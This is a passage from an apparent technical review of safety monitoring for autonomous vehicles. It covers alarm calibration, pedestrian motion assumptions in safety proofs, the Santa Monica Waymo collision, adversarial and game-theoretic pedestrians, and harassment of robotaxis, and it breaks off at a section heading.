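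Engineers usually can't measure the total variation distance (TV) between the calibration and deployment distributions. It is zero if the environment stays the same and they collect the calibration data with the same controller, but with a perfect alarm instead of the calibrated one. A taxi company that calibrates in a dry autumn has no known bound for its first snowfall, because the environment has changed and the company can't measure by how much.

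The method also needs many recorded faults. A total bound of 5% requires at least 20, and a bound of one in a million requires about a million. Thousands of video frames from one drive don't help much, because successive frames resemble each other. Sinha and colleagues therefore use one score per run, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs.

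Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed alarms stayed within the bound, with almost no false alarms even at a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The design has no way to switch back after an alarm, which would be a serious limitation for a robotaxi.

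### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

Three measures describe the quality of an alarm. A false alarm is an intervention when there is no fault or danger. A missed alarm is a failure to intervene in time when there is one. Detection delay is the time between the start of the problem and the alarm.

A long enough delay turns a correct alarm into a missed one. The example car, 10 m from the truck, has less than 0.3 s left to start braking. Zheng and colleagues therefore want monitors to allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) allows for them by counting any alert that comes less than 0.25 s before failure as a miss.

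Some calibrations limit false alarms but not missed alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms on successful runs.

Even when a monitor's false-alarm rate is very low, most of its alarms can be false because real faults are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous perception fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, that the monitor catches 99% of these faults, and that it makes ten checks a second, or 36 million in 1,000 hours.

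| False alarms per check | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Correct alarms in 1,000 hours | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 360 | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 36 | 0.99 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.6 | 0.99 | 22% |

If every alarm triggers hard braking and one false alarm in 200 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor in the first row causes at least 1.8 collisions for each one it prevents. These rear-end collisions would probably be less severe than hitting a pedestrian, but dense traffic would make them more likely.

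Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring an obstacle to appear in several checks in a row. Requiring three checks at ten per second adds 0.2 s of delay, during which the example car travels 1.6 m.

### Simple safety controllers under manipulated lidar

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured how such errors affect two common controllers, an emergency brake that acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 s and adaptive cruise control. Earlier research had shown that objects placed near a road can mislead lidar perception. The study simulated the resulting errors directly in the list of detected objects, so its results show how harmful the errors are but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

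Six driving scenarios were each run 120 times without perception errors. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of these runs, always for a real hazard. The scenarios were then repeated with four types of perception error.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collision in 27.3% of highway runs |
| Phantom object | An obstacle appears that does not exist | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
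| Biased distance | Obstacles seem 20% further away than they are | Braking 0.5 s late on average in highway runs |
| Flickering object | Detections come and go between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The missed objects caused collisions even though the vehicle ahead later reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its danger estimate, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 s. Most of the phantom objects that triggered emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 s.

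Three changes to the controllers helped without changing perception. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7% in the tests with phantom objects. Limiting abrupt changes in braking stopped the oscillation in 78.5% of affected runs. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced highway collisions caused by missed objects from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but trips took 6.8% longer.

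These controllers had no proof of safety and, unlike the monitors described earlier, did not check stopping distances, so the collision rates do not apply to those monitors. But a monitor that relies on the same object list would also lose track of a vehicle that disappeared from the list. None of the six scenarios included a pedestrian.

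## How are pedestrians modelled, and which behaviours are left out?

Once a monitor has detected a pedestrian, it must compute where that person could be while the fallback brings the car to a stop. People can start, stop and turn within a step or two, and they don't follow lanes that the software could use to predict their direction. Engineers therefore assume that pedestrians won't make certain movements, and the safety proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who does.

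### The growing disc

The simplest model is a disc around the pedestrian whose radius grows at an assumed top speed. It allows any change of direction, however sudden, and excludes only people who move faster than that speed. To include everyone, an engineer has to assume a running speed, but the disc then grows so fast that the car barely moves.

Take a child standing 2 m from the car's path who can run at 4 m/s. The child could be in the path after 0.5 s. The example car needs 0.3 + v/6 seconds to stop from speed v, so to be at rest by then it may travel at no more than

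v = 6 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.2 m/s

This is about 4 km/h, slower than most people walk. If the child stands within 1.2 m of the path, the car is not allowed to move, because the child could reach it before the brakes take effect. To travel at 8 m/s, the car would need 6.5 m clear of people on both sides, and few city streets have that much space.

Other models allow higher speeds because they exclude more pedestrian behaviours. The table shows the same calculation for a person standing 2 m from the path, under different assumptions about what they might do.

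| Assumption about the person | Earliest arrival in the path | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at 4 m/s at once | 0.5 s | 1.2 m/s (4 km/h) |
| Walks at 2 m/s at once | 1.0 s | 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) |
| Speeds up at 2 m/s², to 4 m/s at most | 1.4 s | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| Speeds up at 2 m/s², to 2 m/s at most | 1.5 s | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |
| Speeds up at 1 m/s², to 2 m/s at most | 2.0 s | 10.2 m/s (37 km/h) |
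| Speeds up at 0.6 m/s², to 2 m/s at most | 2.6 s | 13.7 m/s (49 km/h) |
| Stays on the pavement | Never | No limit |

The limit on a pedestrian's acceleration matters more than the limit on their top speed. If a child needs two seconds to reach 4 m/s, the car can drive more than five times as fast as it could if the child reached that speed instantly.

### Pedestrians who only walk

In the Munich group's software, Koschi treats a pedestrian as a point with a maximum speed and a maximum acceleration a. After t seconds, the acceleration limit allows the pedestrian to be anywhere within ½at² of where they would be if they continued at their present velocity. The software computes the overlap between this disc and a second region based on the maximum speed, then expands it to account for the pedestrian's body size and measurement error.

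Suppose someone is walking along the pavement at 1.4 m/s and a is 0.6 m/s². The example car needs 1.6 s to stop. Under the model, the person will by then be between 1.5 and 2.9 m further along and less than 0.8 m to either side. A person who turned on the spot and walked towards the road at the same speed would be 2.2 m to the side, well outside the set.

The usual top speed is 2 m/s because that is roughly where walking turns into running. Running is deliberately excluded. As an example of the behaviour a car has to expect, Koschi writes that pedestrians "may walk but not run across the road".

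Pek and Althoff limited pedestrians to 2 m/s and 0.6 m/s² in their BMW tests, so their safety guarantee does not cover a running child. A child who accelerates from standstill at the kerb at 2 m/s² covers 2.6 m in 1.6 s, while the prediction allows 0.8 m. Their settings also include switches for crossing and stopping, both set to "false". In the notation of Koschi's thesis, "false" means that the behaviour is not prohibited, so the prediction probably did allow for a pedestrian crossing the road, but not for one running across it.

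When the software measures a pedestrian's speed or acceleration above the limit, it raises the limit for that person to the measured value plus a small margin. The next plan therefore covers a child who is already running when the sensors detect them, but the guarantee excludes one who starts to run when the car is already too close to stop.

Koschi checked the motion model against recordings of 11 pedestrians filmed from a moving car and 389 on a street in Zurich, and all of them stayed inside the predicted set. This is limited evidence because the check covered only people who were walking, and the figure of 0.6 m/s² came from the same Zurich recordings. Even with independent data, finding no exceptions among 400 people would show only that fewer than about 0.75% of pedestrians break the limits, at 95% confidence. At just under that rate, a taxi that passes 1,000 people a day could still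 meet seven who do.

In four drives on public roads near Munich, with pedestrian limits initially set at 2 m/s and 1 m/s², the software had to raise the speed limit in 5.83% of 15,650 pedestrian observations and the acceleration limit in 6.91%. The raised speed limit averaged 3.39 m/s, which is a running speed. Koschi attributes most violations, for all types of road user, to measurement error or gaps in the car's model of its surroundings, which is plausible for a person tracked at a distance. However, the guarantee also fails if measurement error exceeds the stated bound.

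The group chose a wider limit on pedestrian acceleration, 2 m/s², for a car park test in which it would restrict driving little. A BMW 5 series followed a fixed path at 2 m/s with a planner that ignored pedestrians. The car stopped in front of a pedestrian blocking its way and set off again once the person had walked on. At 2 m/s, the example car would need less than a metre to stop.

### Taking traffic rules into account

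Limits on speed and acceleration alone would still put half the pavement's users on the road within a few seconds. The Munich software therefore trims the prediction by traffic rules, as it does for vehicles. For pedestrians it applies four:

- People may use a crossing when they have priority there.
- Someone who carelessly steps onto the road elsewhere stops as soon as possible, slowing at 0.6 m/s².
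- Nobody crosses away from a crossing. Anyone who does so anyway takes the shortest way, inside a strip 2 m wide at right angles to the road.
- Nobody walks along the road, except within 1 m of its edge where there is no usable pavement.

The software lifts each of these rules separately, as soon as a pedestrian can no longer avoid breaking it. A person walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop at the assumed deceleration, so once they are closer than that, the software predicts that they will enter the road. The low acceleration limit makes the prediction more cautious here, because pedestrians who need more distance to stop are predicted to enter the road earlier.

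A pedestrian standing at the kerb can always stay there, so under the rules, the prediction keeps them off the road until they actually step onto it.

The rules also respond late. In one recording, a pedestrian had just stepped off the pavement at 1.40 m/s. The software lifted the second and fourth bans but still predicted that the person would stop before getting across. Half a second later, the pedestrian had taken one more step and was moving at 1.58 m/s. Only then did the software lift the third ban and predict a full crossing. A car at 8 m/s travels 4 m in that half second, about half its stopping distance.

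Engineers can lift a ban in advance, as the researchers did in one test on recorded traffic, where a man was walking along the pavement looking at his phone. They relaxed the rules for him, so the first plan already included a fallback that kept the car behind him. When he walked into the road, the monitor rejected the next three plans, and the car followed that fallback and slowed down. It sped up again after he had crossed.

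Koschi suggests doing the same for a child playing at the roadside, or for every pedestrian near a school. This would cover much of what the standard settings leave out, but it requires a way to decide when to do it. A map can mark schools, but recognising a distracted adult or a child at play requires learned perception, so the guarantee would depend on software that nobody can fully verify.

Slowing down slightly before anything happens can also give the car more fallbacks to choose from. In another of Koschi's examples, a car at 13.8 m/s approaches a pedestrian who has just walked onto a crossing against a red light. At that speed the car can avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane, where there might be another vehicle, but at 12.5 m/s it can avoid one just by braking.

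### Pedestrians who brake too

RSS treats pedestrians much like cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give each pedestrian a route, such as a zebra crossing or a pavement, and a priority relative to the cars. When there is no clear route, as can happen on a residential street, they limit how quickly the pedestrian can change direction and assume that, in an emergency, the pedestrian moves in a straight line once the response time is over. A pedestrian who is standing still could set off in a straight line in any direction.

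The assumption with the largest effect is that the pedestrian also responds to the danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work through the case of a person standing on a residential road, with a response time of 0.5 s and a limit of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down:

1. The person speeds up for 0.5 s. They cover 0.25 m and reach 1 m/s.
2. They notice the danger and slow down, which takes another 0.25 m.

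The car must therefore be able to stay 50 cm away from where the person is standing. If the person does not notice the car and keeps speeding up at the same rate, they cover 2.6 m in the 1.6 s that the example car needs to stop, about five times the clearance. The model leaves out anyone who is looking at a phone, chasing a ball, too young to judge traffic, or stepping out on purpose to make the car stop.

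Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car entering the route of someone running along a residential road at 10 km/h should do so at least about 15 m ahead of the runner. Their stated values give only about 5 m, so the 15 m must include another allowance or be a mistake. If the car enters further ahead than the required distance and the runner doesn't stop, under RSS the runner is responsible for any collision.

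The priority rules in RSS exclude further pedestrian behaviours. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and do not have to allow for someone running out. The same applies when a person is waiting at a red light in front of a zebra crossing, so a car may pass at normal speed. The car must stop if the person steps out while it still can, but if they step out too late for it to stop, it could hit them and still have complied with RSS.

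A rule like RSS determines who was at fault in a collision, which matters to insurers and courts. It is a poor guide to how many children a fleet will hit, because a car can still hit and injure a seven-year-old who runs into the road, even though RSS puts the child at fault.

### Limits learned from recordings

Engineers can also take the limits from recorded movements. They sort the recordings into behaviour modes, such as standing, walking along the pavement and crossing, and compute a separate reachable set for each mode. While the vehicle is driving, the software classifies each pedestrian into a mode and uses the matching set.

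Suppose, with invented numbers, people walking along the pavement drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s and people crossing move at up to 1.5 m/s. Over 1.6 s, people on the pavement could move about 0.5 m towards the car's path, and people crossing could move 2.4 m. This smaller range of movement for people on the pavement lets the car pass much closer to them.

The method assumes that the recordings contain every kind of movement that matters, that the software picks the right mode, and that the person stays in that mode until the car has passed or stopped. It therefore leaves out pedestrians who switch from walking along the road to crossing it, which is how many collisions begin. Engineers can cover that switch by joining the sets of all modes, but the car then has to keep as far away as it would with no information about the person's behaviour.

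### People the car can't see

Koschi's software also allows for pedestrians the sensors can't see. It adds a phantom pedestrian, representing anyone who might be hidden, wherever the edge of the car's view crosses an area where people may walk. It assumes the phantom could be moving in any direction at any speed from 0 to 2 m/s, and predicts its movements as it would a visible person's.

A phantom restricts the car more than a visible person who is standing still, because the phantom may already be walking. If it could emerge 1 m from the car's path and cross at 2 m/s, it would reach the path in half a second, so the example car's speed limit is again 1.2 m/s.

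How well phantoms protect real people depends on the map. By default, it marks pavements and crossings as places where people may walk, and engineers can add other areas such as car parks. They have to enter doors that people might come out of as extra sources. A gap between two cars waiting in a traffic lane is none of these, so the software would not put a phantom there unless its engineers had planned for it.

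Koschi's experiments did not test pedestrians hidden behind obstacles. The simulated junction had blocked views, but its map had layers only for vehicles and bicycles, not pedestrians. During the drives on public roads, the software assumed the car could see everything within a 100 m by 60 m rectangle, so it placed phantom road users only at the rectangle's edges.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that hidden road users move within set speed limits, and specifically that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out into its way, because expecting the worst from every hidden spot would make the car far too defensive. The limits may vary with the place, so a regulator could require more cautious assumptions near schools. Without such a requirement, RSS leaves out the child who runs from behind a parked car, which is one of the examples they use to introduce the problem.

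### The Santa Monica collision

A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published a preliminary account on 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning, the car had dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving north with no one on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV.

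The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but struck the pedestrian near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 s at 17 mph.

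Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. With the example car's brakes, the human would have to start braking about a third of a second later to produce that difference. The result supports the claim that the car reacted quickly once it could see her. But it compares reactions to the same emergency, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

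The road safety regulator took up that point five days after the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children nearby. NHTSA also wants to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it obeys posted speed limits. Its summary mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue.

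No useful speed would have ruled out a collision. If a child running at 3 m/s comes into view 1 m from the car's path, she reaches it in a third of a second, and the example car could stop in time only if it were travelling at 0.2 m/s or slower.

In this case, though, a slightly lower speed might have been enough to avoid the collision. Because braking distance depends on the square of speed, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph. If Waymo's figure is right, a car travelling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 m earlier, would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming it first saw her from the same distance and braked equally hard.

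## What if a pedestrian acts to defeat the car?

An adversarial pedestrian, real or simulated, moves in a way meant to cause a collision or exploit the car's caution. The term covers three kinds of adversary, and a car that handles one well may do badly against another.

### Three kinds of adversary

In a proof, the adversary is the worst movement that the behaviour assumptions allow, whatever the pedestrian's motive. The proof therefore covers someone who lunges at the car on purpose as well as someone who stumbles, provided both stay within the assumed limits on motion. The proof also relies on the car's sensors, and *Dynamic Deception* by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) shows in simulation that pedestrians acting together can sometimes mislead a car's perception.

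In a test, the adversary is a program that steers a simulated pedestrian towards a crash. Engineers use it to find weaknesses, and they decide how far the pedestrian's actions may differ from what real people do.

On the street, the adversary is a person who knows that the car will stop and takes advantage of it. They seldom want to be hit, but they may want to cross first, hold the car in place or get at somebody inside. A safety proof does not help here, because the car is behaving as proved when it stops and stays stopped while anyone is close.

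### Searching for the likeliest crash

Random simulations rarely end in a crash, so testers search for one. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls everything except the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the program chose each pedestrian's acceleration (two numbers) and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed (four numbers). It repeated the drive many times and learned which choices scored best.

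| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Each step before the run ends | Minus a penalty for how unusual the chosen action is |
| A collision, or too close an approach | 0 |
| Time runs out without one | −10,000, and a further −1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian |

A run that ends with the pedestrian 5 m from the car loses 15,000 points, and one that ends at 2 m loses 12,000, so the search moves towards near misses and then crashes. Once it can produce crashes, it can improve its score only by making the pedestrian's actions and the sensor errors less unusual. It therefore settles on the most likely crash it can find, according to the testers' own model of how pedestrians and sensors normally behave.

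The search tends to find crashes that no car could avoid. One test had two cars and two pedestrians, and coming within half a metre counted as a failure. In all 25 failures, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

Corso and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a bonus for failures in which the road users' paths differed from those already found. With the same amount of searching, the results became more varied:

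| Type of failure | Standard score | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The other remedy was to count a crash only if the car had broken the rules of RSS, the formal duty-of-care model described earlier, for more than a set share of the run. Without this condition, the car was not at fault in most of the crashes, such as one in which the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. Adding the condition led the search to more useful cases, including one in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a person who walked out in front of it.

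Unlike the bonus for variety, the fault condition can also hide crashes that matter. In the version that Corso and colleagues used, a car can only respond improperly once the situation is dangerous. A car that drives past a school too fast and hits a child who runs out has therefore responded properly throughout if it braked as hard as the rules require. The search ignores this crash, even though a slower car would have avoided it.

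### Does an unrealistic opponent make the car timid?

Engineers can also write the adversarial pedestrian's rules by hand. In 2022, Muktadir and Whitehead published a rule-based model of a jaywalker that moves between six states: initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival and finished. The jaywalker can suddenly dash into the road, freeze halfway across or turn back. Turning back is awkward for a car that has planned to pass behind the pedestrian, because that plan depends on the pedestrian continuing to walk.

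Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) object in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* that opponents like this are made difficult at the expense of realism, and that a car tuned against them becomes too cautious. They compared the jaywalker with COMMOTIONS, a model that imitates how people perceive traffic, decide and move. The model can represent individuals with different abilities, and each individual's behavior also varies from one crossing to the next.

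The setting was a zebra crossing without signals, with one pedestrian and one car travelling at 30 km/h. The measure of danger was the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other passing it. Wang and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They created 100 human-like individuals and, for each, searched for the timing of the car's arrival that gave the smallest post-encroachment time. For eight of the 100, it fell below 1.5 s, the researchers' threshold for danger.
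2. They tuned one setting of the car, the distance at which it begins an emergency stop. An optimiser looked for the value between 4 and 25 m that cost the least time while keeping every encounter above 1.5 s and all braking below 2.5 m/s². They did this separately for the eight risky encounters, for the same number of random human-like encounters and for the same number of jaywalkers.
3. They ran the untuned car and the three tuned ones against the 100 human-like pedestrians, each at their riskiest timing.

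| Tuned against | Mean time between road users | Smallest | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned against jaywalkers was safe but drove more timidly, as Wang and colleagues predicted. It braked hard more than twice as often as the car tuned on risky human-like encounters and lost five times as much time. A quarter of a second per encounter is not much, but the hard braking is more serious, especially with another driver close behind. The third row shows that realism alone is not enough, since the car tuned on random encounters still had at least one encounter below the danger threshold.

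No pedestrian in the final test followed the jaywalker's rules, so the experiment measured only the drawbacks of tuning against the jaywalker, not the benefits. The 100 test cases also included the eight on which the second car had been tuned. The controller was crude and yielded to pedestrians only by making an emergency stop.

Those who favour testing against extreme opponents can reply that tests should cover rare behaviour. If one pedestrian in 1,000 does something strange, about 90% of random samples of 100 people will include nobody who does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out group behaviour, cultural norms and signals such as eye contact. A sudden dash is also plausible, given how the girl in Santa Monica crossed the road.

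Most of this disagreement goes away if engineers keep testing separate from tuning. In testing, a crash with a jaywalker who behaves wildly is worth finding however few people behave that way, and finding it takes only computing time. Changing the braking distance affects every trip, so when tuning it, it makes sense to weight each kind of behaviour by how often it occurs and how much harm it could do.

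### Pedestrians who try to avoid the crash

Real near misses are too rare to fill a large test set, so Pu, Xie and colleagues built a generator for them in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026). They trained two neural networks, one for the car and one for the pedestrian, on 336 real conflicts filmed by drones. The networks then continued learning in the CARLA simulator, where they took control whenever a collision was less than five seconds away. The researchers used the trained networks to produce 198,157 episodes at two simulated intersections. In every episode, a car turns right across a pedestrian's path, a turn that traffic signals often allow while people are crossing.

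The episodes look realistic. In a Turing test, people could not tell the generated evasive movements from real ones. The simulated pedestrians also gave way more often when the car was closer or faster, as real pedestrians do.

Pu and colleagues, however, deliberately gave both networks a shared interest in avoiding a collision, because rewarding one for the other's loss would have taught it to attack. They also kept an episode only if the car moved more than 10 m and the pedestrian more than 4 m, so the data cannot include someone who steps in front of a car and stays there. The data set is useful for testing how a car handles a near miss with a person who wants to get out of the way.

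### Why stepping out pays

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. It summarises an argument that *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes for urban planners. The table illustrates the crosswalk game with invented numbers, in seconds lost. Whoever waits loses 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad for either side as losing a million seconds.

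| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car −5 | Pedestrian −1,000,000, car −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −5, car −5 | Pedestrian −5, car 0 |

A pedestrian who waits loses 5 seconds whatever the car does. If the car drives on with probability p, and being hit counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000,000 × p seconds on average. Stepping out is therefore better only when p is below 1 in 200,000. Human drivers are drunk or distracted more often than that, and pedestrians usually wait for them even when the pedestrians have the right of way. With a car that always stops, p is close to zero and the pedestrian saves 5 seconds by stepping out. Once the pedestrian is in the road, stopping is also the best choice for the car.

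*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly concludes that people hesitate in front of a car they believe has a human driver and cross more boldly in front of a driverless one.

The argument holds only if the car has room to stop and pedestrians know which cars are driverless. Someone who steps out 5 m ahead of the example car at 8 m/s will be hit whatever its software does. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* highlights the second condition, which Millard-Ball assumes. If pedestrians can't tell, and 5% of cars have human drivers who fail to stop once in 1,000 times, p is 1 in 20,000, ten times too high for stepping out to be worthwhile. This uncertainty does very little to protect today's robotaxis, because their roof sensors make them easy to recognise.

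People also may not reason this way. The usual prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* that real behaviour does not match this prediction. The payoff table shows what people have an incentive to do, but it can't predict how many will do it.

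### Sequential chicken

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and either side can change its decision in that time. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) model this as a series of games called sequential chicken. The car and the pedestrian move toward the point where their paths cross, and each path is divided into boxes. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to advance one box (slow) or two (fast). Whoever reaches the crossing point first loses no time, but if both arrive together, they crash and both receive a penalty.

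If the car is y boxes away and the pedestrian x, the value of the position depends on the four positions that could come next:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

A program starts from the final positions, whose values are known, and works backwards, solving one small game at a time. In the solution, the car and the pedestrian each choose at random whether to slow down. Both are more likely to slow as they get closer, from a low chance when far apart, but neither is ever certain to. Once only one of them slows, the contest ends and the other goes first.

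The pedestrian hesitates because there is a small chance that the car will not yield. In the payoff table, waiting becomes the better choice if the car drives on slightly more often than once in 200,000 times. But if a fleet faced 1,000 such challenges a day and people kept stepping out, it would deliberately hit someone about every 200 days, which a regulator seems very unlikely to accept. A monitored car could not drive on anyway, because the monitor would brake while the fallback could still stop the car in time, and a pedestrian who knew this could step out every time.

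A milder threat might be enough. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that people dislike a vehicle coming very close even if it doesn't touch them. A monitor permits some close approaches at low speed. At 1 m/s, the example car needs about 0.4 m to stop. If the monitor also allows for the person walking towards the car at 2 m/s, the car must start braking about 1.3 m away, which is still close enough to be uncomfortable.

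Soni and Fox ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real driverless vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to place one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 m/s. A person on board held down a switch that stopped the vehicle when released.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a conflict that somebody had to resolve. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. That split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point to help whoever had lost. The distance at which people yielded is more informative. Almost nobody gave way 4 m from the crossing point, and nearly everyone had done so by the time they reached it, which is close to the curve the model predicts.

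The model fitted best when it treated a crash as equivalent to the pedestrian losing only 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's software used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people to treat a real collision as equivalent to losing something like millions of seconds. They suggest that the volunteers trusted the operator to intervene, or were reacting more to discomfort at the vehicle's closeness than to danger.

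The operator had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The people involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The number of stops is small, but they fit the prediction from Millard-Ball's argument that some people push harder when they know something will stop the vehicle.

### People who have stopped robotaxis

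The volunteers wanted to get past the vehicle, but many of the people who have stopped robotaxis wanted to keep them where they were. That kind of encounter doesn't end when one side goes first, and the person blocking the car gains from every second it waits.

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) uses "griefing", a term from online gaming, for the deliberate harassment of driverless cars, and describes cases from field studies on public roads. Some obstruction is political. Robophilosophy's *Disabling Autonomous Vehicles* recounts how protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in July 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

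Other cases involve the passenger. KQED reported that two men blocked a Waymo carrying a woman on Mission Street in San Francisco by standing in front of it while they asked for her phone number. They needed no tools or technical knowledge.

Violence has followed the same pattern. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that on 11 August 2025 a man walked up to a Waymo with a passenger inside, stamped on its windscreen about five times and caved it in by jumping on it. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an attack in the same city in January 2026, when a man crossed in front of a Waymo, turned back and punched its windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. A taxi driver would have driven away, according to the article.

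The AI Incident Database (2026) lists another attack, which began on 9 May 2026 when a Waymo stopped at a traffic light on an empty road in the Marina District. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) reports that two people smashed the windscreen while the rider sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, the rider could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

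None of these accounts mentions a car hitting anyone, so the cars appear to have behaved as a safety guarantee requires. Such a guarantee does not cover harm that other people do to the passengers while the car is stopped. A stopped car surrounded by attackers is still inside the monitor's safe set, so the monitor does not intervene.

It is unclear how often this happens. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* cites more than 20 incidents that police recorded in Chandler, Arizona, during the first couple of years of Waymo's testing there. People threw rocks at the cars, punctured a tyre and in one case pointed a gun. This count can't be converted to a rate without the number of trips, and it mixes attacks on moving cars with obstruction that depends on the car's caution. Police records from San Francisco may not separate them either. Barmann reports that officers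 classified the attack in May only as "malicious mischief", which doesn't show that anyone was trapped inside.

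## Why are guarantees harder to keep in dense traffic?

A monitored car can get stuck in dense traffic even if nobody obstructs it on purpose. The safety proof holds however crowded the street is, but the car may move only while the monitor can find a plan that passes its check, and such plans become rarer as the street fills up.

In crowds of pedestrians, guarantees are harder to keep mainly because the predicted positions of nearby people merge until they cover the road, and because the predictions leave out how people react to the car. Among closely packed vehicles, the bigger problems are that the lanes the car could escape into are full and that a hard stop endangers the drivers behind.

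### Predictions that cover the road

By the time the example car has stopped from 8 m/s, a person who can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a disc of about 34 m². If people stand at random places with an average of ρ per square metre, discs of area D together cover a share of the ground equal to

1 − e^(−ρD)

With one person per 100 m², people's predicted positions cover 28% of the area, which leaves plenty of gaps. The share rises to 81% with one person per 20 m² and 99.9% with one per 5 m². Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, describe how the combined predictions block every movement, so the robot stops or swings back and forth between two directions.

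Pek and Althoff acknowledge that unsafe regions can grow quickly when a prediction allows for every possible movement. Their fail-safe trajectories limit the problem because the car needs only enough clear space to stop.

### How much clear ground the car needs

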